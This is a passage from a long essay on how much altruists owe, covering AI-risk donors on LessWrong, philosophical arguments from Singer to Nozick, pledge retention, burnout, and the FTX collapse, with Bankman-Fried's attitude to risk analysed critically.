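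Karnofsky later moved from funding work on AI risk to doing it himself. In an interview transcribed on Podchaser, he said he was on leave from Open Philanthropy to look for ways to reduce the risk directly. One was to develop safety standards, under which companies would commit not to build or release AI systems that a systematic evaluation found too dangerous. In 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic. Its co-founder Dario Amodei had worked out the mathematics of the Bayesian adjustment for him before starting the company.

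## A donor who gave everything: how much a cause can demand

Even a donor who trusts an estimate like Salamon's has to decide how much to give. In late 2010 a LessWrong member announced a gift of $2,700 to the Singularity Institute, "the current balance of my bank account", and promised to find a way to give more. The member was commenting on the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a fundraiser in which Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software company, matched donations up to $125,000. At Salamon's eight lives per dollar, the gift would save 21,600 people, or twice as many with the match.

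### What the donor kept

One reader admired the gift but asked how anyone could empty a bank account without risking ruin in an emergency, and whether people ought to do it. The donor replied that they had a high-limit credit card, which they paid off every month, and no other debt. They had no expenses until the next payday, a secure and well-paid job with health insurance, "significant savings in the form of stocks and bonds", and friends and relatives who would help in a catastrophe. So the donor had given away their cash and kept their investments. They had arranged their life this way on purpose, and credited *Your Money or Your Life*, a personal finance book they had read in college. Their only regret was that they could afford to give more but didn't have the cash, because they had spent it on their lifestyle or saved it for their own future.

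The gift reminded another reader of the widow in Mark's gospel who gives her last coins to the temple. The donor was closer to the rich people in that story, who give what they can spare. Some of the smaller donors in the thread may have felt the loss of the money more. A college student gave $100, and someone in India wrote that $500 "really pinches".

The argument then turned to people without such a cushion. One reader thought that a reliable income and an overdraft were enough. Another imagined John, who has only those, gives away his savings and loses his job the next day. Within months he has no money for rent and no credit. A supporter of giving worked out the bet, putting the chance that John loses his job at 3 per cent, the value of the donation at 27 units and the hardship at minus 300:

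0.97 × 27 + 0.03 × (−300) = 17.19

The figure for keeping the savings was about 1. On these figures, John should give unless losing everything is more than 30 times as bad as the donation is good. John's defender said most people would rate losing everything as far worse than that. In a further comment, someone pointed out that anyone who gives $10,000 to the institute must already think this does more good than saving a child in a poor country, and asked whether eviction was really 33 times worse than letting a child die.

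The defender's better answer was that John, if ruined, might never be able to give again. If he built up a reserve first and donated afterwards, the institute would end up with about as much, at far less risk. This argument lets John limit his sacrifice so that he can donate in the future, but it gives his comfort no weight of its own.

### The director's salary

Luke Muehlhauser reasoned the same way in 2012, when LessWrong readers questioned what the institute paid its staff. He earned $48,000 a year for 60-hour weeks, or $15.38 an hour, and thought the institute could buy very little else so cheaply. On a lower salary, he could not afford things that saved time, such as a taxi to the eye doctor, who was an hour and a half away by bus. He also said he couldn't really get by on less, so a cut would make him leave. He thought future civilisations would look back on cutting his pay to save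 money as profoundly stupid. At his rate, the donor's $2,700 would have paid for just under three weeks of work.

Some readers were unconvinced. One suggested that lower salaries would let the institute hire more people, and another recalled two colleagues who had lived in Silicon Valley on about $20,000 a year. Muehlhauser suspected that they had been using up savings or had found unusually cheap housing. A harsher critic told him that if he really cared about the risk he would work for less. A friendlier one thought the taxi was a rationalisation. This reader supported the institute's goals but would never have accepted the pay cut its staff had taken, and argued that an organisation should pay what it takes to hire people because no human being cares enough about strangers to give up everything else.

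The taxi argument can be right, and it can be checked. Three hours on buses cost the institute about $46 of Muehlhauser's time, so a taxi that saved most of those hours was worth roughly that much. But the argument justifies a dinner out or a holiday only if these make him work better. It also has no obvious limit, since somebody on ten times the salary could make the same case, and the person who makes the estimate also gets the money. The friendlier reader's defence allows the dinner, but accepting it means admitting that the director isn't doing all he could.

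### Singer's pond

Neither defence settles whether people may keep money simply to enjoy it. The best-known argument that they mostly may not is Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote during a refugee crisis in East Bengal. It has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. People who can prevent something bad, without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, ought to do it.
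3. By giving to relief charities, well-off people can prevent such suffering and death without a comparable sacrifice.

It follows that they ought to give, and that those who don't are doing wrong, not just being ungenerous. To support the principle about prevention, Singer described a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether the child was ten yards away or in Bengal, or whether other people stood by doing nothing.

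The principle above is the strong form, which requires people to give until giving more would hurt them as much as it helps others. Singer also offered a moderate form, under which they may stop before sacrificing anything morally significant. A parent could then reasonably keep the money for a child's music lessons. Singer saw no good reason to prefer it, but he thought that even the moderate form would transform rich societies, because much of what people buy, such as new clothes when the old ones are still warm, has no moral significance. In his later *Practical Ethics*, he suggested 10 per cent of income as a standard to advocate in public, since people who hear an impossible demand may give nothing.

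Many critics have attacked the premise about what charities can do. In GiveWell's *The moral case for giving doesn’t rely on questionable quantitative estimates* (2013), Holden Karnofsky agreed that figures for the cost of saving a life were open to serious doubt, but argued that Singer's challenge didn't depend on them. If someone gives $1,000 to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, about $900 reaches people who live on some 65 cents a day. That could roughly double what a family of four consumes in a year. The money does much more for them than it would for the donor, whether or not it saves a life.

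Several readers thought this was a weaker argument than Singer's. Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell analyst, replied that the pond is persuasive because a life is worth so much more than a pair of shoes, and that the opportunities open to ordinary donors were at least ten times worse than the one at the pond. Another commenter calculated that it would take 343 hours at the minimum wage to earn the $2,300 it then cost GiveWell's top charity to save a life. The same commenter felt less obliged to fix leaking roofs than to save lives. A third, Vipul Naik, wrote that his desire to donate had fallen considerably as the estimates got worse. Karnofsky answered that nobody could expect figures precise enough for a factor of five or ten to be crucial.

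### Uncertain rescues and future people

The argument for donating to AI risk research has to rest on probabilities. In Karnofsky's version, anyone can see that a family on 65 cents a day needs the money more than a Californian does, but no similar observation shows that a dollar does more at a research institute than in the donor's pocket.

On Salamon's figures, $2,700 had about one chance in 324,000 of making the difference. Taken literally, Singer's principle doesn't apply to this donor, who probably can't prevent anything. That reading seems too strict, because a man who sees a small hat floating on the pond and thinks there is one chance in ten that a child is under it should still wade in. The natural fix is to multiply the harm by the chance of preventing it and compare the result with the sacrifice. But then the duty depends on an expected value, with all the difficulties that Karnofsky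 and Greaves raised. The man at the pond at least knows that pulling a child out would help, whereas a donor may be funding work that makes the danger worse.

If the donor accepts the figures anyway, Singer's strong form demands more for AI risk than it ever did for famine. Someone who gives to the poor can stop once they are nearly as poor as the recipients, because a dollar then does as much good if they keep it. At eight lives per dollar, the donor never reaches that point, because no coat or hot meal is as important as eight lives. The donor should therefore have sold the stocks and bonds too, and should stop only where hardship would reduce what they can earn and give later. John's defender and Muehlhauser relied on this same limit.

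Future people complicate Singer's first premise, which is about people who suffer and die. Distance in time seems to matter as little as distance in space. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The delay doesn't make the injury less bad. But the child in this example exists, whereas if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived in later centuries never exist, and nobody suffers from not having been born. Anyone who counts them needs the further premise that it is bad if good lives never begin.

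Singer accepts something like it. With Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage, he wrote in *Preventing Human Extinction* (2013) that the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of future generations. A donor who disagrees still has eight billion living people to consider. At Salamon's rate, the strong form requires this donor to give nearly everything for their sake alone, so counting trillions of possible people as well would not change the amount. Counting them makes much more difference for a donor who thinks a dollar has a far smaller chance of helping.

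### Saints, commitments and shares

Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) is about people whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends all their time feeding the hungry has none left for reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving a backhand. Nobody needs any one of these, but a life with nothing of the kind seemed strangely barren to Wolf, who was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints. She argued that being as moral as possible is only one of the things worth being, so people can have good reasons to fall short of it, though she didn't claim that saints do anything wrong. The LessWrong donor, who regretted spending on a lifestyle, might take some comfort from this, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether keeping the money was wrong.

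In an emergency, the sacrifice can also be temporary. Hunger was not going to end within Wolf's lifetime, so her saint gives up the oboe for good. People who expect the danger from AI to be over within ten years, one way or the other, could set the oboe aside for just that time. Other things are harder to postpone. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviews guests for 80,000 Hours, said in 2026 that some people in her field had to decide whether to delay having children or not have them at all, because the next few years might be the most important of their careers.

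Bernard Williams argued in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) that people build their lives around commitments, and that a theory that requires them to set these aside whenever the calculation favours something else attacks their integrity. His best-known example is a chemist deciding whether to take a job, but the argument can also be read as a defence of people who would rather not give. For some people, though, the cause is itself the commitment. The LessWrong donor had spent years preparing to "take action without fear", and would have lost something by being more cautious. Williams's argument fits the believer in *What To Do* much better, for whom the cause crowded out everything else. Williams offered no rule for when a commitment has to give way, and the need to save the child in the pond is a strong reason to set most of them aside.

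Liam Murphy, in *The Demands of Beneficence* (1993), objected to Singer on grounds of fairness. He argued that people share the task of helping others, so each has to do only what would be required if everyone did their part, even when others don't. Singer had anticipated a similar objection in 1972, that he need give no more than £5 to Bengal because there would be enough if everyone in his position gave that much. He replied that not everyone would give £5. Murphy's view also has an uncomfortable result in Singer's pond example. If two children are drowning and one of two bystanders walks off, the other has done a fair share after pulling out one child and need not save the second.

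It works even less well for AI risk. If a billion well-off people each gave about six cents, they could cover the $61 million that Salamon's figures imply. The donor gave some 44,000 times that share. A person who gives a fair share to famine relief feeds somebody even if nobody else gives, but six cents towards research may save no one if the research helps only once it is finished.

Garrett Cullity's *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004) examines how small sacrifices add up. After each gift, another small gift would save someone else, and that sacrifice is as trivial on its own as the last. Someone who keeps following this reasoning ends up giving away nearly everything. A modest example is a later comment in the LessWrong thread, apparently by the same donor, reporting another $850. Cullity thought that people could count what they had already given when deciding whether to give more.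 He argued that we save lives largely for the sake of what those lives contain, such as friendships and absorbing projects, and that people who devote themselves entirely to rescue can't have these things. If it were wrong for rescuers to have them, it would be odd for it to be so urgent that others should. He still expected people to give up luxuries that add little to such a life.

Cullity's argument suits this cause better than the other arguments do, because people who fear extinction hope to save a world where people can enjoy things like playing the oboe. But it isn't decisive, because soldiers give up ordinary life so that others can have it, and few people find that incoherent.

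### One salary, three rules

The rules differ widely when applied to Muehlhauser's $48,000. This comparison ignores tax and first assumes that the money goes to GiveDirectly's recipients, who each have about $237 a year.

To apply Singer's strong form, assume that an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to a person with a tenth of the income. Ninety cents of each dollar reaches the recipient, so giving another dollar does more good than harm as long as

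0.9/237 > 1/(income the donor has left)

By this rule, a donor who earns $48,000 a year should give until only about $264 is left. Nobody can live in California on that and keep a job, so the rule also has to take future donations into account. If the donor needs $20,000 a year to stay housed and employed, they give the other $28,000, which comes to $840,000 over 30 years instead of a single gift of $47,736.

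Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that ending extreme poverty would cost $250 billion a year and that people in rich countries earn $50 trillion a year between them. Each person's fair share, and so what they owe, would then be half a per cent of their income.

| Rule | Gives per year | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Until it hurts as much as it helps | $47,736 | $264 |
| The same, but staying in work | $28,000 | $20,000 |
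| 10 per cent | $4,800 | $43,200 |
| Fair share | $240 | $47,760 |

If the same person gives to AI risk research and believes Salamon, the fair share falls to a single payment of six cents, while Singer's rule still requires giving everything above $20,000. The 10 per cent rule comes to $4,800 in both cases, so it is the only one of the three that people can follow without first agreeing on how much good the money does. Ignoring how much good the money does makes the rule hard to defend as a theory of what people owe, but it is practical as a promise because the donor doesn't have to reconsider how much to give with every new estimate.

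### Who keeps the promise

Giving What We Can, which Toby Ord and William MacAskill started in Oxford in 2009, asks people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to highly effective charities for life. Recording donations with the organisation is optional. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59 per cent of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year and only about 30 per cent did so five years after pledging. An earlier evaluation had found that the average pledger's donations held steady over time. With more data, Whitfield concluded that this average falls because some people drop out, while those who remain keep giving around $8,500 a year.

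The evaluation tried to find out whether pledgers who record no donations are still giving. Only about 10 per cent of those with no recorded donations for 2023 answered a survey, compared with 37 per cent of the rest of the sample. Of the 48 who answered, 20 confirmed that they had given nothing to highly effective charities. The others reported giving so much that, if they were typical, the organisation's records were missing nearly $25 million. Whitfield found this implausible and wrote to 50 who had not replied. Six answered that they had given zero, and two more said they had donated but did not say how much.

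If those six people are representative, about 40 per cent of pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023, but six is a very small sample. Most who answered the follow-up meant to give in future or had no income that year. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* has since found that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had estimated, though those who stay give more over time.

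The figures cover every kind of cause, so they can't show how long a person who fears AI will keep giving. They suggest that many volunteers don't sustain even a demand most philosophers would call moderate. A 20 per cent pledge would raise more than a 10 per cent one only if more than half as many people kept it. That supports Singer's choice of a public standard, but it doesn't affect his view of what people really owe, because people still have a duty when they fail to do it.

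### Burnout

People who give their working lives to the cause can drop out too. The best recent evidence on how they feel is a survey that the psychology writer Spencer Greenberg described in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question. They worked on AI, animal welfare and other high-stakes problems, and most were aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in the field. Sixty-eight per cent had trouble switching off after work, 59 per cent had some experience of burnout and 56 per cent felt guilt. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. But 52 per cent said that psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving.

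Greenberg gave no response rate, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer, but a survey of people in a field also misses anyone who has already burned out and left. Nor do the numbers show that fear of extinction caused the distress. When *Nature* surveyed postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51 per cent had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns, and most of them were not working on extinction risks. Short contracts, long hours and competition for few permanent jobs could explain much of the distress in both groups. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says that about 80 per cent of its alumni are still in the field.

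Greenberg tells people who can't stop working that Olympic athletes don't train at their limit every day because they would get injured. Like Muehlhauser's taxi example, this permits rest because rest improves performance. Greenberg's own philosophy, which he calls valuism, is more generous. Under it, people should work out what they value for its own sake and balance those things, without making everything else serve one moral goal. Valuism could therefore justify a holiday for someone who works perfectly well without one, which the athlete argument could not.

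### Guilt and its replacements

People who feel an unlimited duty usually feel it as guilt. Rodriguez told Greenberg that it still seemed simply true to her that a person who isn't doing more should feel guilty. Greenberg called harshness towards oneself "dirty fuel", a phrase he took from Stephen Zerfas. It often works, and many high achievers rely on it, but it does a lot of psychological harm and can end in burnout. He understood why people hesitate to give it up, since they learned long ago that it gets things done, and he suggested trying other motives on small tasks first.

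Karnofsky had offered one such motive in *Excited Altruism*, a 2013 post on GiveWell's blog. He and his colleagues looked for the best ways to give because the search excited them, and he didn't consider it a sacrifice they owed to anyone. Many people find this a relief after Singer. But a lack of excitement wouldn't excuse a man who let the child drown. Much useful work is also dull, and the LessWrong reader who wasn't excited by AI research had left it to others.

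Excitement can also lead people to accept a cause without examining its claims very hard. Rodriguez remembered a high when she first came to believe in existential risks, and said the ideas were almost as enjoyable as a good science fiction novel. Greenberg thought this was common, because people find it very attractive to feel they have special knowledge on which the fate of the world depends.

Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, tried to remove obligation altogether in a series of essays called *Replacing Guilt*. He argued that guilt is useful only as a threat, which works when the prospect of feeling guilty stops a person from doing something. Somebody who feels guilty every day is carrying out the threat repeatedly without changing their behaviour. He advised readers to stop telling themselves what they "should" do and to ask what they would choose after looking honestly at the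 consequences. This advice suits people who already care about the cause and are exhausted by reproaching themselves. Singer would object that some people will look honestly at the consequences and still buy a new car instead of donating, and that someone using Soares's method could only suggest that they look again.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote *You will be OK* for young LessWrong readers whose anxiety about AI worried him. He argued that people who can't control some probability of doom should concentrate on the remaining possibilities, as Americans and Russians did during the Cold War. He thought that even people whose job is to reduce the danger, as his partly is, shouldn't spend all their time worrying about it, because that would be bad for them and make them worse at the job.

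Readers first objected to the title, and on 1 January 2026 Barak added that he obviously couldn't promise that everybody would be OK. He thought the most likely outcome was that most people's lives would improve vastly, and he proposed being OK as a working hypothesis for daily life regardless. One reader answered that people sensibly wear seatbelts and avoid smoking even though these dangers probably won't kill them. Barak agreed, and said he had recommended common-sense precautions of that kind. Another reader, who worked at MIRI, thought Barak had misunderstood what young people were afraid of. This reader said that experts disagreed so widely that nobody starting out could tell what to prepare for, and that someone "making millions of dollars" from what might be humanity's biggest mistake was telling them to lighten up.

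Barak's pay doesn't make his reasoning wrong, but it applies only to risk that a person can't affect. Singularitarians became activists because they thought they could affect the risk. His advice about worry is still good for them, but it leaves open how much they should give or how hard they should work. Rodriguez had reached a similar position from a different starting point. She lets herself feel sad about the futures in which nothing could have helped, and acts as if she lives in one where something can.

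She was still drawn to the idea that great fear was the correct response to great danger. Greenberg asked her to imagine a dial that controlled her fear and to say where she would set it. She said she would turn it much closer to zero, but not all the way.

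## Earning to give and the collapse of FTX

Effective altruists use the term "earning to give" for taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. A donor who lives on $20,000 a year can give away $28,000 on Muehlhauser's salary of $48,000, or $230,000 on a salary of $250,000.

80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* offers two reasons to earn money in order to donate it. Donors can move their money to wherever the need is greatest at the time, whereas someone who trains for a particular kind of work is betting that it will still matter in ten or twenty years. Some people can also contribute more through donations than through their own labour. Jeff, an engineer at Google, earned $250,000 and gave away half of it. The head of a non-profit might earn $65,000, so his donations could pay almost two such salaries. If he had turned the job down, another engineer would have taken it and probably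 given away much less, so most of what he gave would not have been donated without him. The argument assumes that the job itself does no serious harm.

### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, presented the argument for earning to give to him. Bankman-Fried had been thinking of working for an animal welfare charity, but he joined the trading firm Jane Street instead and gave away about half his pay, far above the 10 per cent pledge. He founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and an exchange, FTX, in 2019. According to Pushkin's *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants to Save the World*, he went into the business to make as much money as possible and give almost all of it away, and his fortune grew to more than $20 billion.

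His charitable fund, the Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. EA Forum's *Future Fund* lists a team of five, including MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who had argued with Karnofsky about long shots. The fund's main aim for the year was to run "bold and decisive tests of new funding models", such as giving other people budgets to distribute. For work on AI risk, it awarded $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant on a language model and hoped to learn how people could supervise more capable systems. It also gave $490,000 to a summer programme in AI safety.

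The fund made about $100 million in grants before FTX collapsed that November. Its whole staff resigned and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. 80,000 Hours added a note saying "To say the least, we no longer endorse that" to the transcript of an interview that had presented Bankman-Fried as a model of an ambitious, high-impact career.

### What happened to the customers' money

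FTX customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies, and by 2022 they were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day. Alameda, which Bankman-Fried also controlled, was the exchange's largest customer. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026) sets out the trial evidence for the federal appeals court in New York. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written special privileges into FTX's code that gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit. Some of the money customers thought they were depositing with FTX went into Alameda's bank account. Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried assured the public that FTX kept customers' funds safe and did not invest them.

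Alameda's assets, mostly cryptocurrency, exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion in late 2021 but by only about $10 billion in June 2022. Lenders began to recall their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. Customers' money also paid for investments, political donations and property. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

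A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. The appeals court upheld the conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June 2026. In September Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to decide whether prosecutors could use evidence of customers' losses and whether the forfeiture was an excessive fine. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) noted in late October that the Supreme Court had set no date for deciding whether to hear the case. He has also applied for a presidential pardon.

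Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had believed Alameda could repay the money, because its assets were greater than its debts, and that his biggest mistake was having no risk-management team. He still says he is innocent. The bankruptcy estate has since paid customers 105 per cent of their approved claims. In *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, White attributes a substantial part of the recovery to FTX's investments, particularly its stake in Anthropic. But the estate values claims at the prices of 11 November 2022, so a customer who had held one bitcoin got about $18,000 for it. Bitcoin later rose above $100,000.

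Parker ruled that the repayments made no difference to Bankman-Fried's guilt, because the fraud was complete when he moved the money, however strongly he believed he would return it.

### Double or nothing with the Earth

Ten months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried and introduced him as perhaps "the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away". In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure follower of Jeremy Bentham, who held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value, so they consider a sure gain of one as good as an even chance of two. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

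Cowen then asked whether Bankman-Fried would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. He also asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to know that people from the first Earth would not have settled the second one anyway, and he asked how anyone could be sure of the odds, but he did not refuse. Cowen suggested that he would end up in nonexistence by way of the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a coin-tossing game whose expected prize is infinite although hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried answered that he might end up with "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

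Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After *n* rounds the expected number is 1.02ⁿ, but the chance that any Earth remains is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

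After ten rounds, the expected gain of 22 per cent comes entirely from a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths. A risk-neutral player has as much reason to play the eleventh round as the first, so winning never gives them a reason to stop, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. The odds in each round are slightly better than even, so no single round resembles a Pascal's mugging. The tiny probability results from a series of choices that each look reasonable, as with the devil's tickets in Beckstead and Thomas's paradox.

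### Three reasons to refuse

Risk neutrality is easier to defend when the stakes are money. A second million dollars adds little to a rich person's comfort, but a second million spent on mosquito nets may protect nearly as many children as the first. Altruists therefore have reason to take more financial risk than selfish people. Bankman-Fried accepted this implication, saying on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful "and maybe least successful".

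But a 51 per cent chance leaves little room for diminishing returns. An all-or-nothing bet at those odds is justified only if twice the money does at least 1/0.51, or 1.96, times as much good. A small donor to a large cause can meet that condition, since a few thousand dollars more will not use up the best opportunities. But Bankman-Fried was the largest source of money committed to effective altruist projects. He told Cowen that he could see ways to spend billions a year extremely well, but that altruists would have to invent new ones before they could use all the money they were going to have. If his second $10 billion did even 5 per cent less good than his first, doubling his fortune would do only 1.95 times as much good, and he should have turned the bet down.

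This does not help with Cowen's game, because the people on a second Earth matter as much as the people on the first. Anyone who refuses to play the game has to reject risk neutrality about welfare itself.

Even with a favourable bet, there is the question of how much to stake. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published the standard answer in 1956. Suppose a gambler stakes a fraction *f* of their money, again and again, on an even-money bet that wins with probability *p*. Each win multiplies the money by 1 + *f* and each loss by 1 − *f*, so the average growth per round, measured in logarithms, is

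p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

If a gambler has probability *p* of winning each even-money bet and stakes a fraction *f* of their money each time, their long-run growth rate is greatest where *p*/(1 + *f*) equals (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 2*p* − 1. At 51 per cent, the gambler should stake 2 per cent. Their money will then typically double in about 3,500 rounds. If they stake more than about 4 per cent, it will typically shrink, and if they stake everything, they will lose it all at the first loss.

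Bankman-Fried knew the Kelly rule and thought it too cautious for him. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, he described a bet offered to someone with $100,000, with a 10 per cent chance of multiplying the stake by 10,000. Under the Kelly rule, that person would stake about $10,000. He said he would stake more like $50,000, because the value of money to him was closer to linear than logarithmic.

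Mathematics alone cannot prove him wrong. After ten rounds of the 51 per cent bet, the Kelly gambler's expected wealth is only 1.004 times their starting wealth, against 1.22 times for the gambler who stakes everything each round. Someone who cares only about expected wealth will therefore ignore the Kelly rule. But that person will almost certainly end up with nothing, and so be unable to keep funding researchers, who need to be paid every year.

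The third reason concerns how much of altruists' combined money depends on a single bet. If a thousand altruists each stake a dollar on separate coins at these odds, they will finish with around $1,020 between them, but if one altruist stakes the whole $1,000 on a single coin, there is a 49 per cent chance of losing it all. FTX was much more like the single coin, because the exchange, the trading firm and the Future Fund all failed within days of one another. Organisations that had hired people because they were promised grants lost their funding at the same time.

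The customers were worse off still, because they could lose their own money if Alameda's trades failed but had no share in the winnings if the trades succeeded. The bet had a negative expected value for them whatever the odds.

### Did the reasoning cause the fraud?

The most direct evidence that it did comes from Ellison. She testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fit that view. He had also told her he would toss a coin if tails might destroy the world, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. She said working for him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". Kaplan repeated the coin story at the sentencing and treated it as a theme of the case.

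Ellison testified under a cooperation agreement, so she had a reason to emphasise Bankman-Fried's influence on her. But his interview with Cowen supports her account of the coin flip, and he gave that interview when he had good reason to seem trustworthy.

Effective altruists had, however, published warnings against this behaviour, including 80,000 Hours' advice against harmful careers. When FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that anyone there who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles. He quoted passages from his own book and Toby Ord's that warned against doing harm or giving up integrity for good ends.

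Fraud also has ordinary motives, and Parker described many. Customers' money helped pay for a lavish lifestyle. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that he had often complained to Bankman-Fried about the sums going to property, celebrities and stadiums. The loans, as Ellison described them, also resemble many frauds by people with no particular philosophy, who cover a loss with other people's money and hope to win it back before anyone notices.

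Bankman-Fried denies having stolen, so he has never claimed that he stole for the greater good. A few days after the collapse, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him by message whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He replied that a lot of it was, but not all. He later said he had meant the things companies do to look good. In 2024, MacAskill said he doubted that the fraud came from careful calculation and thought hubris and self-deception were more likely. He pointed to research on white-collar criminals, who seldom seem to weigh the pros and cons before they act.

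Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its links with FTX. In 2024 the charity reported that the lawyers had found no evidence that its staff or trustees knew of the fraud. The lawyers had not set out to discover whether effective altruism's ideas encouraged the fraud. *Time* had reported in 2023 that several of the movement's leaders heard complaints about Bankman-Fried's conduct after a group of colleagues left Alameda in 2018.

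The evidence supports a limited criticism of the reasoning behind earning to give. A person who treats honesty as one consideration to weigh against others has less to stop them from lying when a lie might save the company. But risk neutrality gives no one a motive to buy luxury property, and many people have earned to give without stealing.

The movement's enthusiasm for risk may also have helped to put such a person in charge of so much of its money. If the movement encourages many people to gamble so that they can donate more, its largest donors will tend to be those who took the biggest gambles and won. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these people gambled with their own money. Constantin writes in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that Vipul Naik thought the collapse showed what was wrong with urging young people to take risks such as starting companies. Constantin herself did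 not want to give up calculated risks or ambitious goals.

### Side constraints

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) distinguishes goals from side constraints. If honesty is a goal, a person may tell one lie to prevent five, but if it is a side constraint they may not, because it limits what they themselves may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing the number of lies. Nozick defended side constraints on the ground that people are separate individuals. When someone gives up a pleasure today for better health next year, the same person makes the sacrifice and gets the benefit. When Bankman-Fried used a customer's deposit to pursue his plans, the customer bore the risk for other people's benefit.

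A duty to make large sacrifices does not by itself give someone the right to impose them on others. The man in Singer's pond example ruins his own clothes, and the LessWrong donor emptied their own bank account.

Nozick left open whether a constraint could give way to prevent a catastrophe, and many philosophers think it can. Most people would steal a boat to save a drowning crowd. This exception is a problem for people who believe in AI risk, because for them a catastrophe is always at stake. On Salamon's figures, stealing $1,000 for AI research would save 8,000 lives in expectation. If expected lives were enough to trigger the exception, the constraint would never bind them. A more defensible version would apply only when the danger is immediate and the theft is very likely to avert it, as with the boat. No transfer from FTX to Alameda came close to meeting that test.

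People who reject side constraints still have reasons to follow a firm rule of honesty. One is that they are bad at judging when to make an exception. Suppose a fraud would do 100 units of good if it succeeded and 100 units of harm if it failed, and its planner is 80 per cent sure of success. The planner would calculate an expected gain of 60. But if planners who feel that sure succeed only 40 per cent of the time, the fraud has an expected loss of 20. Calculating more carefully with the same overconfident figure would not correct the mistake, but following a rule against fraud would avoid it. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason in 2000 for distrusting the idea that the end justifies the means.

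Another reason is that cooperation depends on trust. No customer would have used an exchange that announced it would lend out deposits whenever the expected value looked good. Bankman-Fried's plan could work only while customers did not know about it, whereas protesters who block a road usually break the law openly. As Parker put it, "No one opted into having their money transferred under false pretenses to Alameda." If charities and researchers were known to accept such exceptions to honesty, soon nobody would believe their accounts or their warnings about AI.

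These rule-based reasons are weaker than a side constraint in that they depend on the chance of being wrong or of damaging trust. Someone certain that a fraud would succeed and stay secret could set them aside. In practice, anyone who feels that certain has good reason to doubt their own judgement.

### What the grantees owed

Organisations that had taken FTX's money in good faith now held money that might belong to its customers. American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover many payments that an insolvent or fraudulent company made in the two years before it filed, and the Future Fund made all its grants within that period. A supplier who sold FTX something at a fair price, without knowing of the fraud, has a defence, but a charity that received a gift usually does not, because it gave nothing of value in exchange.

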